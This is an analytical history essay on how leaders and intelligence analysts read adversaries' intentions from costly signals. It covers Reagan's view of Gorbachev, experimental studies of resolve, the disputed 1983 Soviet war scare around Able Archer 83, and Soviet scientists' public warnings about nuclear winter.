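Ronald Reagan first met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. The following month he was still saying, in public and in private, that Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals, so the meeting had not changed his mind. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider in 1987, largely because Gorbachev accepted an American proposal on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary. Reagan said that year that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era.

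These acts required real sacrifices, and they had the effect the behaviour thesis predicts. But Reagan also repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev from four summit meetings, and wrote of a "chemistry" between them that was close to friendship. He was also impressed when Gorbachev responded to private requests. Reagan had given him lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and some began to receive exit permits, although neither leader discussed this publicly. Granting the permits was a much smaller sacrifice for Gorbachev than giving up missiles, yet Reagan counted them among the "real deeds" he was seeing from Moscow.

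Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense until late 1987, acknowledged that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the missile treaty Reagan had sought for seven years. But in his 1990 memoir he wrote that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. He had spent less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz, and he regarded Gorbachev's commitment to communism as the best guide to Gorbachev's intentions. Weinberger's private papers were still classified when Yarhi-Milo wrote, so her account of his reasoning depends on memoirs and interviews.

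The intelligence agencies continued to describe Gorbachev's policy as tactical throughout 1987 and 1988, attributing it to Soviet economic weakness and the need to slow American rearmament. They did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had changed theirs.

### Why a costly act can fail to persuade

A low starting probability is not enough to explain Weinberger's position. Suppose, with invented figures, that he first put the probability that Soviet aims had changed at only 0.02, and that the treaty, the withdrawal and the domestic reforms each had a likelihood ratio of 8. If the three were independent, they would have raised his probability to about 0.91. To stay near 0.02, he must have thought that a hostile Soviet leader would probably have done the same things, perhaps as parts of one plan to gain time. In that case, the acts had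 a likelihood ratio close to 1, even though the Soviets gave up a lot to carry them out.

That position was not absurd, because a reformer and a committed expansionist with a failing economy would both have wanted to cut military spending. Reagan and Weinberger disagreed about which kind of leader would have been unwilling to go as far as Gorbachev did.

Reagan found Gorbachev's arms control proposals encouraging by 1987, but the US intelligence agencies treated them as a ploy to weaken Western support for new NATO weapons. Historians therefore cannot infer what a president thought of a foreign leader's words from an intelligence estimate that dismisses them. Yarhi-Milo found no evidence in either Cold War case that American leaders used the estimates to judge Soviet intentions.

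### Experiments on costly signals

Historians cannot learn from archives what Weinberger would have concluded if he had spent as much time with Gorbachev as Reagan did. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly varying the evidence, but researchers have mostly used them to study resolve.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), ran a survey experiment comparing decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, with members of the public. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved the respondents thought a state was, which supports costly-signal theory more than the archival cases do. But the leaders varied a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and the variation followed their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience, which fits the contrast between Brzezinski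 and Vance.

*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), by the Harvard political scientist Kertzer and the same two colleagues, used a conjoint experiment, which describes states by several characteristics and varies them at random to estimate how much each one matters. Ordinary citizens gave considerable weight to a state's capabilities, stakes in the dispute, signals and past actions. They also judged democracies less resolved than autocracies, contrary to a common theory that democratic leaders make more credible threats because voters can punish them for backing down. A group of elite decision-makers interpreted costly signals in much the same way and also judged democracies less resolved.

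A speaker's reputation can also depend on the situation. In *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War* (2023), Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer surveyed Knesset members and six national samples in four democracies. Respondents thought considerably better of democracies as opponents or partners in war than in the crises that precede it. This suggests that a democratic government may have trouble convincing others while war can still be avoided.

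The weight that citizens gave to capabilities seems to conflict with the archives, where leaders rarely cited them. One possible reason is that the citizens were judging a state's resolve in a crisis, while the leaders were judging its long-term intentions. Another is that an experimenter shows respondents all the evidence, whereas Carter and Chamberlain had to choose what to look at, and the selective attention thesis is about that choice. Such an experiment can show how people weigh a signal they have noticed, but not whether they would have noticed it among hundreds of others.

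Leaders usually make these judgements with advisers. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes ran a large group experiment and found that groups began with significantly higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, then changed those estimates less when they received new information. If real cabinets behave this way, a costly signal that arrives after a committee has formed its view may have little effect, even if it would have persuaded each member alone.

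Few experiments can recruit presidents, so it matters whether other people make decisions in similar ways. Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) combined 162 paired treatments from experiments on both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. This makes the public samples more informative, though a survey cannot reproduce the experience of having been deceived in person.

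### Whether trusting a personal impression is reasonable

A rationalist can accept most of these findings and still deny that the leaders were irrational. If Gorbachev's costly acts were consistent with both reform and a temporary respite, Reagan had good reason to look for other evidence, and meeting Gorbachev was an obvious way to get it. Trager's argument that costless diplomatic statements can be informative supports this reply. In a later review of research on diplomacy, Trager (2016) also considers inadvertent signals, which a leader might give in a long private conversation. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, had never met Brezhnev and similarly said he had to allow that the president might understand the Soviet leader better than the agency did.

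Yarhi-Milo calls relying on personal impressions rational "in some sense" but extremely risky. The risk in Chamberlain's case was that a leader planning to break a promise has every reason to appear trustworthy. Suppose an honest leader makes a good impression with probability 0.8 and a practised deceiver does so with probability 0.6. An observer who initially puts the probability that a leader is honest at 0.30 should raise it only to about 0.36 after a good impression. To be as confident as he was after Munich, Chamberlain would have had to believe that very few deceivers could fool him.

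Intuition can also favour distrust. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by Cold War American officials and a case study of Reagan. They found that intuitive thinking tends towards retaliation and standing firm, while careful analysis tends towards diplomacy. A leader who relies on instinct may therefore be too trusting of adversaries they have met and too suspicious of others.

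Reagan's meetings probably gave him better evidence than Chamberlain's did, because Reagan could ask Gorbachev for something and see whether he did it. Some of Reagan's apparent trust in Gorbachev's personality may have been a judgement about his record of keeping promises. Historians working from archives have difficulty separating the two, since leaders seldom explain which evidence changed their minds. A leader may also cite a personal impression to defend a policy he prefers for other reasons.

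All three cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, because Yarhi-Milo could not get comparable records from the dictatorships. The last case begins in 1985, so it does not cover the 1984 estimates of whether Soviet leaders feared an American attack. She also did not try to determine whose method was more accurate. She writes that a researcher would first have to establish what the leaders of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union believed their own intentions to be.

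## The Soviet war scare of 1983

In late 1983 NATO was about to install new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Soviet officials said that one type, the Pershing II, could reach Moscow from West Germany within minutes, leaving their leaders almost no time to tell an attack from a false alarm. Between 1981 and 1984 they warned repeatedly, in public and in private, that the danger of nuclear war was growing. In 1984 American intelligence analysts dismissed most of these warnings as propaganda. A presidential board criticised them for this in 1990, but historians still disagree about who was right.

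The argument has lasted partly because people use the phrase "war scare" for three different claims. The first is that Soviet leaders feared for years that the United States was gaining the ability to carry out a first strike, a nuclear attack that would destroy their forces before they could use them. The evidence for this is good. The second is that they feared an attack in a particular week of November 1983, under cover of a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83. The evidence that they expected one that week is weak. The third and boldest claim is that they were ready to strike first, but there is almost no evidence that anyone in Moscow considered ordering a strike.

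### What Soviet leaders said

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, told a closed conference of his officers that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for nuclear war. Jones takes this account from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain and later defected.

Two months later Andropov gave a milder assessment to Erich Mielke, who headed East Germany's secret police, the Stasi. He said the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". He thought Washington wanted enough military superiority to make the Soviet Union give way without a fight. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found the record of this conversation in the Stasi archive. Andropov had no foreign audience to frighten on either occasion, so propaganda does not explain the difference. He may have exaggerated at the conference to make his officers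 work harder.

Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982. In June 1983 he met Averell Harriman, who had been the American ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War, and alluded to nuclear war four times in a short opening statement. Harriman thought Andropov had "a real worry that we could come into conflict through miscalculation". But a leader could sincerely fear war by miscalculation while thinking a deliberate American attack unlikely.

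On 4 August 1983 Andropov told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, to use every means that might obstruct the new missiles. He added, according to the working notes that Jones published, that "diplomatic propaganda actions must complement and reinforce each other". Historians seldom find so clear a record of strategic signalling, but it does not settle whether the alarm was sincere, since frightened leaders would also have wanted to stop the Pershing II.

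Soviet citizens heard the warnings too. Soviet media accused the Pentagon of making "horrendous plans" for a long nuclear war. In October Andropov sent party organisations a letter declaring that the fatherland was truly in danger. According to reports that reached Washington, officials read it aloud at closed meetings across the country.

During the Second World War, British analysts had trusted German promises of a new weapon partly because disappointing the German public would hurt Goebbels. That reasoning works less well for a warning, because the government can take credit for preventing the attack if none comes. John McMahon, the CIA's acting director, also pointed out in February 1984 that Soviet leaders had previously used international tension to mobilise their population.

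### Project RYaN

RYaN, an acronym of the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, was a programme in which the KGB and its allies watched for signs that the West was about to strike. Gordievsky said Andropov announced it in his May 1981 speech. Miles thinks it may have officially started a year later, when the Warsaw Pact's intelligence chiefs met to discuss early warning.

The idea behind it was sensible, because a government can hardly prepare for nuclear war without moving people, weapons and supplies, and an observer who tracks enough of these movements might notice the preparations in time. On 17 February 1983 the KGB sent its London station a directive with seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to identify shelters and evacuation sites, check the stocks of blood banks, and watch the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as well as the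 heads of churches and banks.

A Stasi list from November 1984, which Miles describes, went further and included unusually full car parks, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

Many of the signs of war that KGB stations looked for were poor indicators. A car park could be full because of a budget crisis, for example. Gordievsky said that stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Headquarters could therefore ask for signs of war, receive some, and become more worried, which the presidential board later called a "self-reinforcing cycle".

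RYaN is still good evidence of concern, because the Soviet bloc kept it secret and put real effort into it. The KGB's secret annual reports for 1981 and 1982 also emphasised detecting a sudden attack. In 1988 CIA analysts concluded that the programme "resulted from high-level political concern". But a government can look for signs of an attack without expecting one soon. Jones notes that American agencies were compiling their own list of warning indicators for the Warsaw Pact in 1985.

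Miles's main point about RYaN is that it barely worked in 1983. The KGB housed it in a research institute rather than an operational department. About a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The agencies did not settle their final list of 292 indicators until 1986. They also planned to use computers to weigh the evidence, which many of their own officials distrusted. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, noted in 1985 that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles.

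This is strong evidence against the popular story that RYaN convinced the Politburo war was coming. It is weaker evidence that Soviet leaders were not afraid, because frightened leaders can also sponsor a clumsy programme, and officers abroad were already collecting information. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". He also wrote that his Soviet partners "had become obsessed with the danger of a nuclear missile attack". Miles quotes the first remark and Jones the second, both citing page 222 of Wolf's memoirs.

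### The alert during Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a command post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised making decisions and sending messages without moving troops. It ended Autumn Forge 83, a months-long series of NATO manoeuvres. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with chemical weapons and then nuclear strikes. Historians usually date the exercise from 7 to 11 November, although one American general recalled that it began on 3 November.

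NATO ran Able Archer every year, but the 1983 exercise had some new features. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) mentions that NATO used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and that aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. During Autumn Forge the United States had also flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. But the White House kept Reagan and Vice President George Bush out of Able Archer to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

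The general was Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe in 1983. In January 1989, shortly before retiring as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he wrote a letter about what he had seen. The State Department's historians printed it in 2021, in an *Editorial Note* at the end of a volume of records on Reagan's Soviet policy. The letter remains the most detailed public account of the Soviet alert.

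According to Perroots, the Soviet air force's fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November. Regiments had orders to arm one squadron each and hold it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to fly without its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading a combination of real weapons it had never carried before.

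A second American intelligence report, dated 2 December, described preparations in the Soviet 4th Air Army "for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The presidential board's study added that the Soviets moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They also suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

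Other evidence suggests a more limited response. Replying to Perroots's letter, CIA analysts pointed out that no other Soviet strategic forces went on a similar alert. Sergei Akhromeyev, then first deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, later said that there had been no general military alert. Some missile bases did raise their readiness, but according to Miles, the officers in the bunkers heard that it was for the 7 November holiday, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

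Miles also argues that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons. Anyone who thought that Able Archer concealed a real attack would have been unlikely to end the alert then. This would be one of his best arguments if the date were certain. But the board reported that the flights were suspended until 10 November, and Perroots recalled photographs from about 9 November of fully armed aircraft on alert at a base in East Germany. The accounts are compatible if the order to stand down took a day or two to reach every unit.

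Perroots advised his commander not to raise the readiness of American aircraft in response. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known then what was in the December report. If he had recommended an alert, Soviet commanders would have seen NATO aircraft preparing for action during a nuclear exercise. The week could therefore have become dangerous even if nobody in Moscow expected an attack when it began.

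### American judgements from 1983 to 1990

On 30 December 1983 CIA analysts reported that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'". They thought Moscow wanted to stop the missiles, divide NATO and push Washington towards a softer policy, and did not expect a military confrontation soon. They knew of Andropov's letter and of a Western visitor who had described an "obsessive fear of war". They seem to have reasoned that because the warnings served Soviet policy so well, policy was enough to explain them. The August Politburo notes show that the analysts were right about the motive, but not necessarily about whether Moscow expected a confrontation.

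In January 1984, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote that Soviet leaders were "not overly nervous" about an immediate confrontation but very nervous about the next five to ten years, when the military balance might shift decisively against them. Later evidence has supported his view more than it has supported most of the longer official studies.

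British intelligence had been receiving Gordievsky's reports, and British concern led the American agencies to review the matter in more detail. They produced a Special National Intelligence Estimate, dated 18 May 1984, whose principal author was Fritz Ermarth, the CIA's national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union. He and his colleagues wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation".

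They argued that each Soviet action had its own military or political purpose, "sufficient to explain it". Moscow had raised readiness only in selected air units, which they took to show that it did not expect a NATO attack. They added that Soviet officials had shown no fear of an American attack in private diplomatic exchanges over the previous six months.

Each action can have a persuasive explanation of its own, but several unusual actions in the same year make a common cause more likely. That cause could have been the new missiles rather than fear of an imminent attack.

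The limited alert was better evidence, but it was too weak to justify the estimate's tone. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst starts with a 0.30 probability that Soviet leaders feared an attack that week. Leaders who feared one would order a wide alert with probability 0.6, and leaders who did not would order one with probability 0.02. The absence of a wide alert then lowers the analyst's probability to about 0.15. If frightened leaders would often hold back, perhaps to avoid provoking the attack, the 0.6 might be only 0.3, and the analyst's probability would fall only to about 0.23. The presidential board later complained that the estimate did not specify what precautions frightened leaders would have taken, which readers needed to know to judge how much the limited alert proved.

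Jones objects to the claim about private exchanges because Andropov had told Harriman of his fears and two sources had warned Matlock of the mood in Moscow. But Harriman saw Andropov in June 1983, almost a year before the estimate, and one of Matlock's conversations took place that October. In December the other source, an American academic, described Soviet officials as "literally obsessed by fear of war". His report fell within the six months but was not a diplomatic exchange. The objection therefore does not disprove Ermarth's sentence, though readers could easily have thought the sentence covered more than it did.

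On 19 June the CIA's own director, William Casey, weakened the message in a memorandum to Reagan that amounted to an argument about costly signals. He wrote that blustering is meant to burden the opponent while placing little burden on the blusterer. The Soviet armed forces had delayed the rotation of their troops and stopped helping with the harvest, both of which were expensive. Casey thought this gave the Soviet expressions of concern "a dimension of genuineness" that intelligence reports often missed. Reagan called the events "really scary".

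The next day Ermarth and a colleague, David McManis, drafted talking points for Casey, explaining that he had not meant to suggest any immediate danger. Casey's argument is evidence against the view that the Soviets were only bluffing. But the measures he cited, like shelter-building, are consistent with preparing an attack as well as fearing one, and American analysts had last seen the Soviets withdraw military help from the harvest before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Casey himself presented the measures as signs of growing Soviet aggressiveness. A second estimate, in August 1984, acknowledged six months of extraordinary activity and repeated the May judgement almost word for word.

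Reagan did not necessarily need to know whether the Soviets' fear was real. His former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled his reasoning in a conversation that the CIA recorded in December 1988. Either the Soviets were paranoid, and Washington could not let that bother it, or they were pretending to be afraid, which was even more reason to ignore them. Reagan was more curious in his diary, where he wrote on 14 June 1984 that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" and that he wanted to meet the Soviet leader and explore this.

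McFarlane's account changed. In 1988 he said that neither Gordievsky's reports nor the Soviet campaign had caused Reagan's turn towards diplomacy. According to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, he and other officials later thought that learning of possible Soviet paranoia had helped to persuade Reagan. The 1988 account is closer to the events, but it survives only in a CIA memorandum.

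Gordievsky defected in 1985, and his fuller report reached American agencies that October. He said Soviet leaders feared that the United States might attack without a crisis first, probably during an exercise. Perroots's 1989 letter then prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on intelligence. The board's members and staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews.

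In February 1990 the board rejected the certainty of the 1984 estimates, writing that the "evidence then did not and certainly does not now support such categoric conclusions". Ermarth's team had treated the air force alert as a somewhat larger counter-exercise than usual. The board gave more weight to the alert's nuclear preparations and grounded aircraft, and concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack.

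The board was less consistent about how serious the concern had been. In one passage it had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried by Able Archer, but in another it found the depth of their concern difficult to gauge. It also admitted that it was using information the 1984 analysts did not have. Its criticism of the analysts' method was more persuasive. They had explained away facts that did not fit one conclusion, instead of giving the president alternatives and telling him the risk of being wrong about each. The board reasoned that mistaking real fear for propaganda could contribute to a nuclear war, so even a modest chance that the fear was real deserved the president's attention.

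### How well the evidence separates fear from propaganda

| Evidence | How it fits real fear | How it fits propaganda | How well it separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings about American missiles | Frightened leaders would want to stop the missiles | So would leaders who only wanted a political victory | Hardly at all |
| Andropov's letter and other domestic alarms | The party had to prepare people for danger | A foreign threat rallies the public and excuses hardship | Weakly |
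| RYaN | Leaders wanted warning of a surprise attack | A secret programme could not influence Western voters | Well for long-run fear, but poorly for fear in a given week |
| Gordievsky's reporting | KGB headquarters demanded signs of an attack | Headquarters may have inflated the threat for its own reasons | Fairly well for alarm in the KGB, but weakly for the Politburo |
| Dispersal and forward movement of nuclear forces | Forces outside their depots are harder to destroy | Visible deployments put pressure on NATO | Weakly if visible, better if hidden |
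| Air force alert in November 1983 | Commanders wanted aircraft ready if the exercise was a cover | A show of strength needs an audience, and much of the alert was secret | Fairly well, but routine caution could also explain it |
| Lack of general mobilisation | Frightened leaders may avoid provoking an attack | Leaders who feared nothing had no reason to mobilise | Fairly well against fear that week, but poorly against long-run fear |

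Some CIA analysts thought the Soviets wanted the United States to detect their military activity, hoping this would make Washington more conciliatory. The grounding of the aircraft does not fit this explanation very well, because the Defense Intelligence Agency did not report it until a week after it began. The delay also counts against Miles's suggestion that the alert was partly a reminder to Washington that Soviet forces stood ready, although some of the measures may still have been signals.

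Explanations other than fear and propaganda are also possible. Large NATO manoeuvres regularly led Soviet forces to take precautions. The CIA analysts who answered Perroots also suggested that Andropov had encouraged a sense of threat at home to win the army's support for his bid to become leader. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought that instability in the leadership was the main cause of the Soviet measures. Even Gordievsky told his debriefers in 1985 that he had never believed in the threat and that the hysteria around RYaN might have been an internal political ploy.

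### The case for long-run fear

Historians disagree less about this claim than the titles of their works suggest. Jones and colleagues regard the 1990 report as the strongest evidence that the scare was real. Miles calls it "the war scare that wasn't", but his documents contain much evidence of fear about the long run. Warsaw Pact analysts worried that accurate new American missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons in a first strike and that Reagan's planned missile defence would stop the rest. When the alliance's defence ministers met privately in November 1983, they dropped the usual boilerplate and discussed how the West was pulling ahead.

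Several witnesses support this picture. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence for the party's Central Committee, recalled that his department treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and organised night shifts so somebody was always on duty. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer told the CIA that his Soviet colleagues were obsessed with the parallel to 1941, when Germany attacked the Soviet Union by surprise. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, later wrote that he did not think the Soviets "were crying wolf", although they might not have believed an attack was imminent.

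This is mainly evidence that Soviet leaders feared what the United States might soon be able to do. It is less clear that they thought Washington had decided to attack. Andropov told Mielke in 1981 that Washington was not willing to start a war, and according to Miles, the defence ministers never considered that NATO might strike first. A government can sincerely fear losing its ability to retaliate without believing that its rival plans to attack.

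### Fear of an attack in November 1983

The case that Moscow was afraid that week began with Gordievsky. He remembered seeing urgent telegrams from KGB headquarters on either 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases. He concluded from them that Moscow feared the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun. Historians have not found the telegrams in the archives, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time do not recall them. The RYaN documents that Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that the programme existed but do not connect it to Able Archer.

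Akhromeyev accused Gordievsky of inventing the story to improve his standing in the West. That is possible, but Akhromeyev had an interest in protecting the General Staff's reputation. Miles prefers the historian Mark Kramer's explanation that KGB stations passed on every rumour, a nuclear exercise would produce some, and Gordievsky could have misread a report of one such rumour.

Perroots's letter helps Gordievsky's case a little. Gordievsky knew nothing about the secret air force alert, so his memories and the American intercepts are independent. But his memories suggest alarm at KGB headquarters, while the intercepts suggest caution in the air force, and neither shows what the Politburo thought.

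Miles's strongest evidence comes from the Politburo's meetings after the exercise. On 15 November, four days after the exercise ended, the Politburo discussed only domestic matters. On 24 November it talked mostly about the economy and decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace, as they had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September. Leaders who had just feared for their lives would probably have discussed the danger.

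Jones replies that historians lack the minutes of some meetings and that Andropov was governing from a hospital bed, where he could summon ministers and generals without leaving a Politburo record. Miles answers that the Politburo had met without Andropov to discuss the airliner, and that Andropov's security staff remembered no emergency visits in November. Many of the people he would have summoned, or their close colleagues, also denied that there was a scare. Together this evidence is persuasive, but it depends heavily on the memories of people who might have preferred to forget a panic.

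Some of those denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because Soviet officers did not know the exercise as Able Archer at the time. An officer who says he never heard of it may not recognise the name. Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer, but he named Autumn Forge, the larger series to which it belonged, among the most dangerous exercises. The testimony of General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, is better evidence because it does not depend on the exercise's name. He vividly remembered the tension of 1983 but insisted that nobody had expected an immediate attack.

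The Soviet bloc also had good information about NATO. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Gelii Batenin, a General Staff officer, said the Soviets listened to hourly test signals on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise an order to fire. An East German military report described the rehearsal of nuclear escalation as part of the exercise rather than a reflection of what NATO expected. The report's title refers to Wintex/Cimex 83, a companion exercise, but Miles thinks its contents cover both exercises. The Czechoslovak review was equally calm in tone, but it dates from 1984, when it was already clear that nothing had happened.

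Miles uses the false alarm of 26 September 1983 in a similar way. A Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was mistaken, and the General Staff accepted his decision at once. Commanders who expected an attack might have been harder to reassure. But the system was only a year old, and they may have trusted it so little that its warning would not have alarmed them even if they had expected an attack.

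Together, this evidence makes it unlikely that the Politburo feared an attack that week. Some air force commanders or KGB officers may have feared one, but the available records do not establish how many did or how seriously. The *Editorial Note* by the State Department's historians states that the Soviet military had "unquestionably" reacted differently from previous years but that the reason remained unclear.

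The strongest part of Ermarth's defence of his estimate is his argument that the CIA had so many Soviet military manuals, or "cook books", that it could distinguish preparations for a real confrontation from Soviet leaders "just rattling their pots and pans". He was probably right that the leadership did not expect war. But his estimate acknowledged "inadequate information" about how the Soviets interpreted American exercises, which was the point in dispute.

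Gates came to regard the downplaying of Soviet fears as a major intelligence failure, while Ermarth answered that it is easy to second-guess the CIA in hindsight. Hindsight can explain why the board knew more in 1990, but not why analysts in 1984 expressed so much confidence while admitting such a gap in their knowledge.

### Readiness to strike first

In the most dramatic accounts, the Soviet Union nearly started a nuclear war in 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, describes the events as at least as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis. Such accounts often treat plans for a pre-emptive strike, an attack meant to forestall one by the enemy, as evidence that leaders were considering such a strike.

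The Soviet Union did have plans to strike before an American attack landed. General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff wrote that a Soviet exercise in 1983 rehearsed a pre-emptive offensive, launched after reliable information that the enemy's leaders had decided to attack. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told an American interviewer that pre-emption was the basic Soviet nuclear posture. Vitalii Tsygichko, a General Staff analyst, instead described a plan to launch missiles once an American attack was under way. In either case, Soviet commanders would first have needed convincing evidence that the United States had decided to attack or was already attacking, and nobody has shown that they thought they had it.

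The orders given to the aircraft in East Germany do not settle the matter, because they would have had to be ready to "destroy first-line enemy targets" in either a pre-emptive strike or a counterattack. The 1990 board left both possibilities open, writing that some forces appeared to be preparing "to preempt or counterattack". Miles adds that a pre-emptive nuclear strike required the Politburo's involvement, and no known record shows the Politburo, or Andropov from his sickbed, discussing one.

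Perroots's letter has improved the evidence about what Soviet air units did, but as an American officer he could not see why their commanders gave the orders. Soviet General Staff records might explain their reasons. Some British evidence is also missing. The National Security Archive was still fighting in 2015 for the release of a report entitled *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War against NATO*. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee prepared a separate study of Able Archer, which was still secret when Miles wrote. A former member of the committee has said that its conclusions were even less alarming than those of the American board.

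## Soviet warnings of nuclear winter

In the second half of 1983, while Soviet officials were warning about the Pershing II, Soviet scientists began telling foreign audiences that a nuclear war would darken and freeze the planet. Unlike Andropov's fears, this warning rested on calculations that other scientists could check, and they found serious mistakes. American analysts also found plenty of evidence that Moscow was using the results for propaganda. They suggested that Soviet officials did not believe the warning, but had much weaker evidence for this.

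Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would block so much sunlight that temperatures would fall sharply over much of the world. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in the Swedish journal *Ambio* in 1982. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and known by their initials as TTAPS, estimated its effects in *Science*. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) summarised their main case as a war with 10,400 weapons and a total yield of 5,000 megatons, equivalent to 5 billion tons of TNT. The fires produced 225 million tons of smoke, which cut sunlight in the northern mid-latitudes by more than 95 per cent for over a week. According to the CIA, surface temperatures could fall from an average of 13°C to about −17°C within 30 days and would stay below freezing for about three months.

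These figures were very uncertain because the amount of smoke could vary by a factor of ten or more, and the TTAPS model left out the warming effect of the oceans. Later models that included it gave a cooling of around 10°C instead of up to 30°C. A smaller TTAPS scenario became politically important because it suggested that even a limited war could be disastrous. In it, 1,000 weapons totalling 100 megatons burned about 100 cities and still caused a large cooling, although its assumptions about smoke differed from those in the main case.

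### What Soviet scientists said in public

Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet effort and was its best-known spokesman. Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Academy's Computing Center, built the main Soviet model with his colleague Georgi Stenchikov and presented it at conferences across the West.

Soviet scientists' public claims went well beyond those of TTAPS. In April 1984 Aleksandrov said that a nuclear war of any size, even one of 100 megatons, would either wipe out the human race or reduce it to a level "lower than prehistoric". That August Nikita Moiseyev, the Computing Center's deputy director, wrote that 100 to 150 megatons would be enough to "ensure the end of life on earth". Some Western scientists had also suggested that humanity might die out, and the CIA acknowledged that exaggeration was not limited to the Soviet side.

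Velikhov told a forum in Washington in December 1983 that 100 megatons could cause a nuclear winter. Leon Goure, a defence contractor's analyst who had also written about Soviet civil defence, pointed out in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985) that Velikhov did not mention that this figure assumed attacks on cities alone and very efficient burning. Goure also noted that another Soviet speaker at the forum, the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, put the threshold at 500 to 1,000 megatons. The difference suggests that the two men were not repeating a figure agreed in Moscow.

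The political instructions, however, were clear enough. In May 1983 Boris Ponomarev, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee, told a conference of more than 500 Soviet scientists in Moscow to "demonstrate the grave consequences of a nuclear war" and to expose American proposals on medium-range missiles as deceptions. The conference set up a committee of scientists against the nuclear threat, chaired by Velikhov. Ponomarev's instructions, like Andropov's remarks to the Politburo that August, are direct evidence of strategic signalling but not of what either man believed.

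Velikhov had been more cautious at first. In an August 1983 article, he wrote that there were "still many question marks" about the effects of nuclear war on the atmosphere. By December he was citing the 100-megaton threshold without qualification. He may have become more certain because TTAPS had presented its results in the meantime, or he may have seen how useful those results were.

Soviet citizens heard less about nuclear winter than foreigners did. Between August and October 1984, Soviet foreign broadcasts and press releases discussed it about once a week. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov first published their study in English, and an abridged Russian version appeared only in 1984. Goure compared the English and Russian texts of a speech by the physicist L. P. Feoktistov. In English, Feoktistov said that American bombs could burn all the forests in the Soviet Union, but in Russian he spoke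 only of forests covering 10 million square kilometres, without saying where.

Even a government that believed in nuclear winter would have had reason to keep it from its own people, so doing so does not show that the Soviet warnings were insincere. In July 1984 a Soviet civil defence journal warned instructors that knowledge of modern weapons must not "morally disarm our people". Andropov's letter of October 1983 shows that the party was willing to alarm citizens when this encouraged vigilance. Nuclear winter was less convenient at home because it made surviving a war look hopeless.

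### Mistakes in the Soviet model

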